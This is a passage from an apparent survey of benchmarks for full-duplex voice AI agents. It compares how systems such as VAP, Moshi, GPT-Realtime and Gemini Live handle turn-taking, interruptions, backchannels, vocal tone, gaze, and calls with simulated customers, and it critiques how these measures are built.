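| Kyutai's detector | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1,007 ms | 89.8% | 8.1% | 559 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms | 10.7% | 9.3% | 159 ms |
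| OpenAI, voice activity only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms | 99.0% | 45.8% | 184 ms |
| Simple loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms | 99.6% | 44.5% | 123 ms |

The best system on both tasks was Voice Activity Projection (VAP), a model that continuously predicts which of two speakers will be talking in the next moments. It detects 84.5% of turn ends after a median of 368 ms, and 94.5% of interruptions after 994 ms. The fast detectors do badly on interruptions because "mhm" starts much like "no, wait", so a system that decides within 200 ms has to guess.

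In the recordings used by Eskimez and colleagues, interrupted actors kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after the interruption began. An agent that stopped after one second would be quicker than that, so VAP's delay of nearly a second may be a less serious weakness than Eskimez and colleagues consider it.

Systems differ more clearly from people at the ends of turns. Excluding interruptions, the actors began their turns a median of 151 ms before the other person had finished. People usually begin about 200 ms after the other person finishes, and the actors were earlier partly because their conversations have so much overlap. About 64% of speaker changes began in overlap, compared with 43% in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers from the early 1990s. When there was no overlap, the median gap was 380 ms. No system with an acceptable false-positive rate came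 close to the actors' timing. The loudness threshold did, but only by reacting to almost two thirds of pauses.

A system that matched the actors' timing would also lose credit because the scoring window opens only 250 ms before the end of a turn. If half of all human entries come more than 151 ms early, many presumably come more than 250 ms early and would fall outside the window.

Every system made more false interruptions in casual talk than in arguments. VAP's false-positive rate was 13% in casual talk and 9% in arguments, and the rate for OpenAI's voice-activity detector was 54% in casual talk and 38% in arguments. The usual explanation, that friends chatting produce more backchannels (about 5.2 a minute against 3.1 in arguments), is incomplete, because the false-positive rate is a share and doesn't rise merely because there are more backchannels. The mix of events also helps explain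 the difference. Of the labelled events that are neither turns nor interruptions, backchannels make up about 45% in casual talk and 35% in arguments. The rest are mostly noises and laughter, and a cough is presumably easier to dismiss than a "right". Practical tasks fit this pattern, with 47% backchannels and the same 54% false-positive rate for OpenAI's detector. A developer who tests an agent only on heated arguments, expecting them to be the hard case, will therefore underestimate its false-positive rate in casual talk.

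### Full-Duplex-Bench and its measures

Most of the systems in *TurnBench* are detectors, which are parts of an agent. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whole agents by playing them a short clip and analysing the audio they return. The field has no agreed protocol, but the *Full-Duplex-Bench* series is among the most widely reused, according to *What Did I Just Say?* (2026).

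According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 has 353 clips in which the user pauses, 55 in which a listener would give backchannels, 119 in which the user finishes a turn, and 200 in which the user interrupts. Some clips are recordings of real people and others are synthetic speech.

The main measure is the *take-over rate*. A clip scores 0 if the agent stays silent or gives only a backchannel, and 1 if it says anything else. The rate is the average score over the clips. It should be high when the user finishes a turn or interrupts, and low when the user pauses or tells a long story. *Latency* is the time from the end of the user's turn, or from an interruption, to the agent's reply. After interruptions, a language model also rates the reply's relevance from 0 to 5.

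One of the two measures specific to backchannels is *frequency*, the number per second, so 0.1 means one every ten seconds. A higher frequency isn't always better, since a listener who says "mhm" after every word would be annoying, but comparisons often treat it as better.

The other measure, *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, compares when the agent gives its backchannels with when people gave theirs. Suppose we cut a clip into segments. Let *p* be the share of human backchannels in each segment, *q* the agent's share, and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is

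½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over the segments. It is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have no segment in common.

For example, people might put 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of their backchannels in the first, second and third segments, while the agent puts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The first sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35), or −0.161 + 0 + 0.257, which is about 0.096. The second sum has the same terms in reverse order, so the divergence is also about 0.096 bits.

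That is a low score for an agent that gave most of its backchannels at the wrong end of the clip. Published scores are far higher, typically between 0.65 and 1. One likely reason is that agents give few backchannels. If an agent says "mhm" only once, its whole distribution is in one segment, which differs greatly from any pattern that people spread over the clip. The formula also doesn't account for how far a backchannel is from the right moment. If people gave no backchannels in either of two segments, it penalizes an "mhm" that just missed the right moment as much as one ten seconds away.

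*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) adds speech that starts while the agent is talking. The user may interrupt, give a backchannel or speak to someone else, or a voice may come from the background. The agent should respond to the interruption and keep talking through the other three. The benchmark records whether the agent responded or resumed, how quickly it stopped, and how quickly it began a new response.

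The results Chen and colleagues reproduce for two commercial systems from 2025 show why all four situations are necessary. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of interruptions, but also to 91% of side conversations and 93% of background speech, neither of which called for a response. It stopped speaking within about a quarter of a second no matter who was talking. Gemini Live resumed its own speech after 99% of side conversations but responded to only 33% of real interruptions.

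### One system, several verdicts

A high take-over rate at the ends of turns means little without the rate during pauses. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned Qwen3-Omni, a turn-based audio model, into a full-duplex one. When the new model processed sound in 80 ms chunks, it started speaking after 99.2% of turn ends, about half a second after the user finished, but stayed quiet in only 21.3% of pauses. With chunks of about a second, it stayed quiet in 61.6% of pauses but took 1.38 seconds to reply.

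Subtracting the take-over rate in pauses from the rate at turn ends gives a rough idea of whether a system can tell the two apart. From Chang and colleagues' figures, the difference is 67 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5, 31 for Nvidia's PersonaPlex, 21 for the 80 ms version of their own model, 4 for Freeze-Omni and 0 for Moshi, which took the floor in every clip of both kinds. Freeze-Omni had the shortest latency in the comparison, at 0.29 seconds, but it answered only about a third of the turns, and latency can be measured only on the turns a system answers.

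*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial systems, including GPT-Live, using synthetic user speech. The pauses last 1.5 seconds, and an answer is on time if it starts between 50 ms before the user finishes and 2.5 seconds after. The table shows the percentage of clips that each system passed. Each percentage is based on 18 to 30 clips.

| System | Waits through pauses | Answers on time | Gives backchannels | Carries on through the user's "mhm" | Handles interruptions |
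|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77 | 97 | 60 | 97 | 93 |
| GPT-Realtime 2.1 | 87 | 93 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 46 | 96 | 50 | 83 | 100 |
| PersonaPlex | 75 | 18 | 83 | 77 | 93 |
| Freeze-Omni | 50 | 97 | 0 | 40 | 73 |
| Moshi | 29 | 4 | 78 | 70 | 36 |
| Cascade | 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 23 |

GPT-Realtime is the best at waiting through pauses, but a user's "mhm" disrupts it half the time. PersonaPlex gives backchannels well but usually answers too late. The cascade has two perfect scores, but it gets one of them, for speaking through the user's "mhm", only because it cannot detect any sound while it speaks.

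The cascade's score of zero for pauses also depends on the test. The cascade treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, so it was bound to fail with pauses of 1.5 seconds. The median pause in *TurnBench* is about half a second. An earlier benchmark, *Talking Turns*, found that a similar cascade took the floor in only 37.1% of pauses, as He and colleagues note.

GPT-Live has the highest overall timing score, 86%, partly because its connection was slow. He and colleagues timed every system at the point where a user would hear it, and GPT-Live's audio arrived about 1.5 seconds late. Its server reports its own clock, so they could also calculate when the model had started to speak. By that measure, it spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses and began 21 of 30 answers before the user had finished, and its timing score fell to 56%. The delay had moved most of the early starts to moments that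 count as acceptable under the scoring rules, so the same model would interrupt more on a faster connection. The instructions may have made it more likely to speak early, since they told the commercial systems to correct grammar on request, and GPT-Live interrupted some pauses with unrequested remarks about commas. The servers for GPT-Realtime and Gemini report no such clock, so nobody can make the same correction for them.

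Moshi's results vary widely between benchmarks. It takes the floor after nearly every turn on *Full-Duplex-Bench*, responds to 23% of turn ends on *TurnBench*, and answers 4% of questions on time on *InteractionBench*. In a short clip, Moshi starts talking almost at once, which *Full-Duplex-Bench* counts as taking the floor and He and colleagues count as a false start. In the 12-minute conversations of *TurnBench*, it gradually falls silent.

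The same test can give different results for the same system. PersonaPlex took the floor in 31% of the synthetic pauses in *Full-Duplex-Bench* in Kim's run (*DiffuPlex*, 2026), 58% in the public results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, and 68% in Chang and colleagues' run. Model settings, prompts and random variation could all contribute. A difference of 20 points between two systems therefore means little if the figures come from different papers.

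In *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran 12 full-duplex systems through 1,290 trials in English and Chinese and often found good content with bad timing, or the reverse. Some of the commercial results are already becoming outdated, since *TurnBench* and *InteractionBench* both tested Gemini 3.1, while *μ-Bench* (2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Live among current systems.

### More than one right moment

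A recording preserves only one outcome, and often another would have been just as good. In the sleigh-dog conversation that Sacks and colleagues recorded, *TurnBench* would count the half-second of silence as a pause, because the man went on to answer his own question. If an agent helpfully answered "huskies" during that silence, its response would be scored as a false alarm.

One remedy is to compare an agent with what people usually do. In *Talking Turns* (2025), Arora and colleagues trained a judge model on Switchboard. Lu and colleagues describe it as checking whether an agent speaks, pauses and gives backchannels when people would. Such a judge can accept an answer that nobody gave in a particular recording, but it can also be wrong. When Eskimez and colleagues ran the turn-taking predictor from *Talking Turns* on their own recordings, it detected 82.6% of turn ends but only 57.3% of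 interruptions, so its judgments about interruptions warrant some caution. The predictor also learned from only one kind of conversation.

*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues that the right moment to respond depends on what the speaker wants. A two-second silence is odd after "What time is it?" but may be a sign of respect after "Do you think I should leave him?" "Who does he think he is?" may not need an answer.

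The TACT benchmark has 9,728 excerpts from five collections of conversations, plus some synthetic ones. At least three annotators judged what the speaker wanted at each decision point, choosing from six intentions: to get an immediate answer, a considered answer, or no answer because the question was rhetorical; to keep the floor; to get a backchannel or help with the sentence from the listener; or to abandon the turn. Their labels and a language model's judgement together give a probability for each intention, so a speaker can be rated 70% likely to want an immediate answer and 30% likely to want a considered one.

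Shamsaie and Modarressi then worked out how people time their responses to each intention. People start within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wants an immediate answer, 12% when the speaker wants a considered one, and 7% when the question is rhetorical. When a speaker invites a backchannel or help, most responses begin before the speaker has finished.

The timing score compares the agent with this human pattern. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that a person would have responded by time *t*. The agent has its own curve, *A*(*t*), which is 0 until it starts speaking and 1 from then on. The penalty is the area

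∫ *w*(*t*) (*P*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))² d*t*

from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. The weight *w*(*t*) is larger at moments that matter more for that intention. An agent that is slightly late loses a little, while one that answers a rhetorical question at once loses a lot. Scores for length and overlap complete the total.

The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, and people scored 0.86. All the systems did best when the speaker wanted an immediate answer and much worse when the speaker wanted a considered answer or none at all. Moshi responded within a second at least 95% of the time, whatever the speaker wanted. It ranked second under a reconstruction of the *Full-Duplex-Bench* scoring, which rewards speed, but tenth under TACT.

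People differ in how long they pause, so the systems also received a profile of each speaker's habits. When Shamsaie and Modarressi swapped in the profile of someone with opposite habits, the systems hardly changed their timing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their timing with the right profile and with the wrong one was at most 0.024, compared with 0.23 for people.

The strongest evidence for this approach is that TACT's scores correlated at 0.81 with human raters' judgements, compared with 0.46 for the older scoring. A version that used the intentions but kept simple pass-or-fail windows reached 0.62, so knowing the intention explains only part of the improvement. Some of the agreement with raters may come from the design, because the expected amount of silence for each intention is based on annotators' ratings of how acceptable silence would be. A score based partly on such ratings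 should be closer to human judgements of timing.

TACT's absolute scores also need careful interpretation. An agent that never speaks scores 0.42 on the pause excerpts, not far below gpt-realtime-2's 0.50. People score below 1 because their timing naturally varies, so an agent that always picked the most typical moment could in principle outscore them without being a more pleasant partner.

### French conversations and human scores

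Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, built two French versions of *Full-Duplex-Bench*. One uses Canadian telephone calls from 1996, mostly between family and friends. The other uses European French conversations about hotels and tourism, in which a hidden person answered people who thought they were talking to a machine.

Most timing measures behaved similarly in French and English, but ratings of replies fell sharply when a system spoke the wrong language. PersonaPlex, which speaks English, scored 4.7 out of 5 on the English interruptions and about 0.15 on the French ones. A timing measure can therefore work in a language that the agent doesn't speak.

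Timing norms can vary between languages even when the measures are stable. Typical gaps between turns in Japanese and Danish differ by less than half a second. Windows of two or three seconds are too wide to detect that difference, so an agent could pass in both languages while seeming rude in one of them. Reply times also vary with the setting within a language. In the French phone calls, people typically took 0.17 seconds to reply, compared with 0.33 seconds in the hotel conversations.

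Soltani and Boulianne also scored the human listeners in the recordings as if they were agents, which is a useful check on the measures. The listeners did well, but far from perfectly. In the phone calls, they took the floor in 19% of pauses and after only 77% of turn ends. The 77% is odd, because the researchers had chosen those clips from places where the listener replied within a second. Presumably some replies were so short that the software classified them as backchannels. The timing of the listeners' backchannels had a divergence of 0.59, so an agent with 0.65 may be nearly as good as the measure can show.

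Machines score better than people on some measures. In the phone calls, PersonaPlex responded to interruptions after 0.35 seconds, while people took 1.59 seconds. In the hotel conversations, a French cascade's replies were rated 3.5, against 2.8 for the human operators' replies, although the cascade took more than four seconds to respond. An agent tuned to maximise these scores would be faster and more thorough than people, but it might be tiring to talk to.

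### A recording cannot react

To test Gemini and Moshi, Eskimez and colleagues played each model one side of a recorded conversation and had it take the other person's place. The recorded speaker was still answering the original partner, so nobody answered the model's questions. Moshi gradually fell silent, which might be a fault that would also appear with a live user or a result of talking to someone who never responds.

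An agent's mistakes also don't change what happens next in a recorded conversation. Suppose an agent interrupts Ana after "I could cook on Friday, but". In the recording, she finishes her sentence as if nothing had happened. In a live conversation, she might stop, lose her thread or get annoyed, and whether the agent then apologised and let her continue would matter more to her than the interruption. Scoring against recordings also understates the harm of slow replies, because a recorded user never reacts to the agent's silence by asking if it is still there.

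Interruptions are especially hard to test with recordings, because an agent must be speaking before anyone can interrupt it. Eskimez et al. therefore did not score full-duplex models on interruptions. He et al. had their software wait for the agent's reply before playing the interruption, but they lost some of the control that makes recordings attractive. The interruption reached some systems 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into their replies and others 1.6 to 2.9 seconds in, so the systems no longer faced quite the same test. The second version of *Full-Duplex-Bench* replaces the recording with an automated examiner that responds to the agent, but this makes results harder to reproduce, as *Instruct-FD* points out.

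## Reading tone, gaze and facial cues

People convey part of their meaning through pitch, pace, sighs, nods and glances away, which a transcript usually omits. A cascade, which converts speech to text before generating a reply, loses most of this information. Audio models receive the sound itself, and some also receive video, so they could use these cues. It is hard to establish whether they do, because an agent can often guess a suitable reply from the words alone.

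### The same words in two tones

The usual solution is a control that changes only the cue. For example, a dental surgery's voice agent might say, "The first free appointment is Thursday at eight. Shall I book it?" In one recording, the caller answers "Thursday's fine" quickly and brightly. In the other, the same caller sighs and says the same words slowly, with a falling voice. The agent should book the appointment after the cheerful answer, but ask whether another time would be easier after the reluctant one.

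An agent that always books is right in one of the two recordings, as is an agent that always double-checks, so each scores 50% while ignoring the tone. If an agent must act correctly in both recordings to earn the point, both score zero.

Developers also have to decide how heavily to penalize each mistake. *UUBench* (2026), a benchmark for avatars, grades responses to a user's wordless sounds on a scale that goes down to −3. It takes off one point if the avatar reads too much into a sound and asks an unnecessary question, but three if the user's voice and words signal a reservation and the avatar proceeds as though they had agreed.

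### Hearing a tone without acting on it

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) applied this kind of control to four live systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the agent is an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insists that nothing is wrong, either calmly or while crying. In another, a bank customer who sounds calm or frightened authorises a transfer of $8,400. In the third, someone agrees to volunteer at a food drive, either sincerely or sarcastically. Each system handled each version five times.

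All four systems always ended the call with the crying person and always enrolled the sarcastic volunteer. They approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested by a frightened caller. Yet when the researchers played the callers' opening lines and asked directly about the tone, three of the four systems reliably recognised the distress, fear or sarcasm. Five human listeners also heard the intended emotion in every emotional clip, so the cues were audible.

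Instructions helped only in the transfer scenario. When told not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened transfers and still approved most of the calm ones. But they kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20 calls. With a milder instruction to pay attention to how the caller sounds, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five frightened transfers but also three of five calm ones. Without the calm recording for comparison, this would have looked like an improvement.

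Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency services. In this benchmark, VoxParity, the agent picks an action from a menu and software checks it against a key. Mangla compares each system's score on the audio with its score on the written transcript, then subtracts the same difference for a cascade:

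gain = (*A* − *T*) − (*A*₀ − *T*₀)

*A* and *T* are the system's scores on audio and transcript, and *A*₀ and *T*₀ are the cascade's. The second bracket removes changes that come only from transcription, such as a misheard number. This bracket is 0.01, so nearly all of a system's gain comes from its use of the sound. A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero.

Eleven of the 23 systems that accept both audio and text passed, including only one of the seven live voice agents. On calls with an audible cue, the median system scored 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade.

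When the best four systems had recognised panic, gasping or grief, they followed the words rather than the voice in only 6% of cases, but they did so in 52% of cases for quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. This is discouraging for rapport, since everyday conversation contains far more resignation and irony than panic. Some of the answers scored as correct are debatable. For example, when a sobbing customer offers $40 towards a debt, the agent is supposed to start a hardship review instead of taking the payment. About 20 volunteers who made the same decisions also followed the words more often for quiet states than for alarm (26% against 7%), so part of the difference may come from the scenarios.

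For the best four systems, Mangla estimates that perfect recognition of the cues would raise scores by only 0.04, while perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. On emotional cues, these systems gained 0.33 from the audio when the scenario's policy included instructions for responding to the caller's state, and nothing when it didn't. A bank can write a rule for frightened customers, but rules can't cover every cue a caller might give.

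Another remedy is to have the model write down what the user's tone conveys. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested two small audio models that helped a simulated user choose among options such as flights. Often a hesitant "That could work..." was the only sign that the user wanted something else. Adding the sound to the transcript raised the success rate only from 14.3% to 15.1%. The rate rose to 39.6% when the models first wrote down whether the user's reaction left the matter resolved or unresolved, and then used that note.

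Mangla found a much smaller gain from a similar step. Before acting, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how the caller sounded, which raised its score by only 0.03. The model often understated the emotion in these notes, describing one sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". The note's format may explain the difference, since a choice between "resolved" and "unresolved" leaves less room for understatement than a free description.

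### The Real World Voice EQ Bench

The voice AI company Hume released a broader test, the Real World Voice EQ Bench, in July 2026. Two of its four parts test how well systems read a voice, and the other two test the quality of synthetic speech and the accuracy of transcription.

The speech-to-speech part of *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tests whole agents. Recorded users say "yes" while sounding afraid or reluctant, call on a bad line, panic, or become hostile. English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who don't know which system they are hearing, then rate whether the agent understood the tone, responded suitably, stayed useful under pressure, sounded natural, and steered hostile callers back to their problem. They gave 48,053 ratings to 15 systems, but across only 50 scenarios.

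The speech-understanding part scores answers against labels instead of using raters. A model receives one or two clips and answers a question, such as which emotion the speaker expresses or whether both clips have the same speaker. The best model chose the right emotion from 48 labels for 22.7% of clips. When asked which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best model was right 88.5% of the time. As in FACET, requiring an exact label is harsh, so the comparison task is probably better evidence of what the models can detect in speech.

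The benchmark also has its own control, in which each agent responds either to the audio of a message or to its transcript. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four of the 15 systems got better ratings with the audio and ten got worse ones. On ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with the audio and five did worse. Nine systems did better with the audio in one set but worse in the other, while GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from it in both.

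Ayllon and colleagues conclude that access to audio does not guarantee that an agent uses vocal emotion. The two-tone experiments support this, but nine or ten scenarios provide little evidence about any single system. Five of the 15 systems were cascades or similar pipelines, so they had little chance of benefiting from tone.

One of those pipelines, Inworld's agent built on GPT-4o, nevertheless got the highest rating for responding to an ambiguous tone, scoring 3.36, just ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 at 3.34. Presumably a tactful reply to ambiguous words often satisfies listeners whatever the tone was. A good rating for "emotion understanding" is therefore weak evidence that an agent detected any emotion in the speaker's voice.

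Hume has a commercial interest in these results. Its announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), ends with an offer to evaluate customers' models, and the benchmark includes one of Hume's own speech models. Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with Hume in January 2026 that included hiring Hume's chief executive, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is the only agent in the top five on all five speech-to-speech measures. Hiding the systems' names protects the ratings from favouritism, but Hume chose the scenarios and the measures.

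### Automated judges and human listeners

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an audio model as the judge. Ayllon and colleagues compared seven such models with human raters on synthetic speech, but not on conversations. The models agreed most with the raters when there was a definite answer to check, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly or matched an emotion named in the instructions.

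Across all expressive speech, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 without the items whose text or instructions revealed the intended emotion. Agreement was also weak on whether a voice suited an acting role and whether it still sounded like the same person when shouting or whispering. A judge that has to infer what a user's tone meant faces a task closer to these hard cases.

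*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using 5,175 pairs of clips that test style, speaking rate, emphasis, and the speaker's age and gender. Automated judges trailed people by 32 percentage points on average and did especially badly on ties, where they should have reported no difference. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) ran the two-tone control on the judges themselves. Judges that did well on a matching task were often less reliable at their usual job of choosing the better of two replies.

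The results in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) don't necessarily contradict this, because ranking systems is easier than judging single replies. Across 416 pairs of replies, an automated judge's ranking of systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. Suppose one system gives the better reply in all of 200 pairs, and the judge picks it only 60% of the time. The judge still prefers that system in about 120 pairs and ranks it first. The ranking is reliable only if the judge's errors are fairly random. A judge that always prefers sympathetic wording would rank the systems wrongly no matter how many pairs were tested.

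A poor judge can also make a test unreliable before any agent takes it. Mangla used a Gemini model to check most of VoxParity's clips for the intended cue, but its judgments matched people's on only a third of the 61 clips used for comparison. Some systems tested on VoxParity may therefore have lost points for missing cues that were barely audible.

### Gaze and faces on video calls

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, tests agents on visual cues using 237 clips of real video calls between two people. Each clip centres on one event, such as a laugh, a nod, or a glance away during a pause. The software streams one person's side of the call to the agent in real time and records the agent's response. The sound is continuous, but most models get only one video frame per second, so a quick nod can fall between frames.

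GPT-4o then scores the response from 0 to 5 on up to three criteria. *Fluency* measures whether the agent takes part naturally, without talking over the user or delivering a monologue. *Conversational flow* measures how well it times its speech around the cue, and *visual grounding* measures whether what it says fits the cue's meaning.

In the *VideoFDB* rubric, if the user looks away while thinking, an agent gets 0 for talking immediately and 4 for waiting until the user resumes. To get a 5, its reply must also show that it took the glance as a sign of thinking. If the user nods while the agent is talking, the agent gets 0 for stopping and at least 4 for continuing fluently.

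The human reference scores come from rating the other person on the original call in the same way. These people averaged 4.20 for conversational flow. The five stronger models scored between 2.20 and 3.54, and two weaker open models scored 1.37 and 1.57. The people had an advantage because the user in the recording was responding to them.

The table shows scores for each kind of cue when the agents had video. Each model figure is the average of the scores Mazumdar and colleagues report for the five stronger models.

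| User's cue | People | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause within a turn | 5.00 | 3.04 | 1.96 |
| Emotion shown on the face | 4.08 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Nonverbal interruption | 4.12 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| Nonverbal backchannel | 4.12 | 2.71 | 1.41 |
| Averted gaze during a pause | 3.71 | 2.80 | 0.91 |
| Laughter | 3.86 | 3.32 | 0.54 |
| Coughing, scratching and similar | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |

Mazumdar and colleagues name pauses, nonverbal backchannels and averted gaze as the largest deficits. In these averages, pauses are also among the largest, but the deficits for facial emotion and nonverbal interruptions are larger than those for nonverbal backchannels and averted gaze. The order is uncertain because there are only 13 clips of pauses and eight of nonverbal interruptions.

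The visual counterpart of the two-tone control runs the same clip with and without video. An agent that uses what it sees should do worse without video. Six of the seven models scored higher overall without video and one scored the same, though most of the differences were small. MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best model, scored 3.40 with video and 3.44 without.

Some models described what they saw instead of joining the conversation. Mini-Omni2 commented on the user's appearance in about nine out of ten clips. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini gave nearly the same replies with and without video. MiniCPM-o did best at two video frames per second, and its speech became increasingly incoherent at higher rates.

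The control also shows a problem with the visual grounding score. OpenAI's gpt-realtime scored 3.59 without video and 3.02 with video, although an agent that sees nothing should score poorly. Its instructions may have helped, because they were based partly on a description of the video before the cue. A friendly reply may also happen to suit a smile the agent never saw.

GPT-4o also works without the video, using transcripts and other models' captions. Three judge models usually scored within a point of each other, but they all worked from the same captions, so they could agree and still miss a nod or frown that the captions left out.

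### A robot's own gaze and gestures

An agent with a face or body also sends cues, even while it listens. Mazumdar and colleagues tested two animated avatars driven by Gemini 2.5's speech. The avatars scored about 3.5 for fluency, against 4.4 for people, but only 1.71 and 1.13 for suitable nonverbal cues, against 3.18 for people. The avatars' movements follow their own speech, so they cannot nod while the user is talking. An audio-only test would not detect this.

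A physical robot makes scoring harder because its gaze affects what the person does next. If a robot asks a question while looking down at a game board, the person may assume it is still thinking and wait. An audio log would show only a long gap, which could look like hesitation by the person. To find the cause, researchers have to record the robot's gaze as well as its speech, and they need a live partner who can react.

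*Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people played a word-association game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO looked mostly at the player's face in one condition and mostly at the board in the other. Every participant experienced both conditions, in random order. The control is looser than with two recordings of the same sentence, because a language model generated the robot's lines and the words could differ between conditions.

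Many robot studies rely on questionnaires instead. In *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026), participants rated statements such as "The robot responded at appropriate times" and "Pauses in the interaction felt appropriate." These ratings describe participants' overall impression but don't identify what caused it. Someone who felt rushed might have been reacting to an early reply or to the robot staring at them during a pause.

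A well-timed gesture can still be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks a robot, "So I should stop taking the tablets?" and the robot nods to show it is listening. The nod is well timed as a backchannel, but the user may take it as a yes. Whoever scores the nod has to consider the question it followed and what the user did next.

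## Conversations with simulated callers

A simulated caller is a program that plays the human side of a spoken conversation. Unlike a recording, it reacts to the agent. If the agent talks over it, it can stop, repeat itself or keep talking. Most simulated callers play customers, because companies want to know whether a voice agent can handle a return or a missed flight, but they can also play negotiators or patients.

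Usually, a language model is given a written role and goal, writes the caller's next line and passes it to a speech synthesiser. Deciding when the caller should speak is harder. If the caller always waits for the agent to finish, the test cannot show how the agent handles interruptions.

### A phone call in steps of 200 milliseconds

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 customer-service tasks from an existing written benchmark into phone calls. The tasks cover shop orders (114), telephone accounts (114) and flights (50). The agent can look up and change records in a database. It passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state and the caller has heard everything the task requires.

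The software runs each call in 200 ms steps. In each step, the agent and the caller send each other exactly 200 ms of audio, so both can talk at once. The commercial agents in the test measure time by the amount of audio they have received, not by the clock, so the software can pause the call between steps while the caller's language model, GPT-4.1, decides what to do. The agent receives no extra silence during these pauses.

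The caller waits for a second of silence before answering. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether it should say "mm-hmm". If the agent interrupts, the caller keeps talking for a second and then stops. After interrupting the agent, the caller keeps talking for up to five seconds.

Each task runs under two conditions. In the clean one, the caller has an American accent, there is no background noise and nobody interrupts the agent. The realistic one adds varied accents, street noise, lost fragments of audio, coughs, interruptions, backchannels and remarks to other people in the room.

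In one realistic call, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Eight seconds in, Google's agent says "Hello!" in the middle of the customer's explanation. A minute later, the customer interrupts to say "Jigsaw first", and the agent stops but stays silent for five seconds. Later, it correctly keeps talking when the customer says "mm-hmm".

Some of the scoring is debatable. At one point the caller says "Give me a moment", and the agent stops and replies "Sure, take your time." The benchmark counts this reply as an error because it treats the caller's remark as meant for someone else, but many people would have answered the same way.

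The table shows the results for three agents from late 2025 and early 2026. The last four columns come from the realistic condition. *Reaction time* is the average of the agent's delay before answering and its delay before stopping when the caller interrupts. *Responsiveness* is the average of the share of caller turns that get an answer and the share of interruptions to which the agent yields within two seconds. *Selectivity* is how often the agent correctly ignores backchannels, coughs and side remarks.

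| Agent | Tasks passed, clean | Tasks passed, realistic | Reaction time | Responsiveness | Agent interruptions per caller turn | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini Live 2.5) | 31% | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI (gpt-realtime-1.5) | 49% | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI (Grok Voice Agent) | 51% | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's perfect responsiveness and its 6% selectivity probably have the same cause, since an agent that reacts to every sound will also react to the ones that matter.

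### How much is lost between text and voice

Ray and colleagues compare these scores with that of GPT-5, which passed 85% of the same tasks in writing. By that standard, the voice agents keep only 30 to 45% of a text model's ability under realistic conditions. But GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, and the voice agents did not. GPT-4.1, a text model without such reasoning, passed 54%, barely more than Grok did in clean calls. On the telephone-account tasks, Grok passed 58% by voice and GPT-4.1 only 34% in writing. Much of the apparent gap between voice and text therefore comes from the voice agents having no time to reason before they answer.

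Later results fit this explanation. Sierra's *τ-voice*, an update from the customer-service company where most of the benchmark's creators work, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest gain, 29 points in about two months, came from an xAI voice model that reasons.

Because software controls every part of a simulated call, Ray and colleagues could add one difficulty at a time to the clean shop calls. Accents lowered the average pass rate by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered Grok's pass rate by 18 points but that of Google's agent by only 1. The accents were synthetic, and each belonged to a persona with its own way of talking, which may account for some of the effect.

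### Separate scores for accuracy and experience

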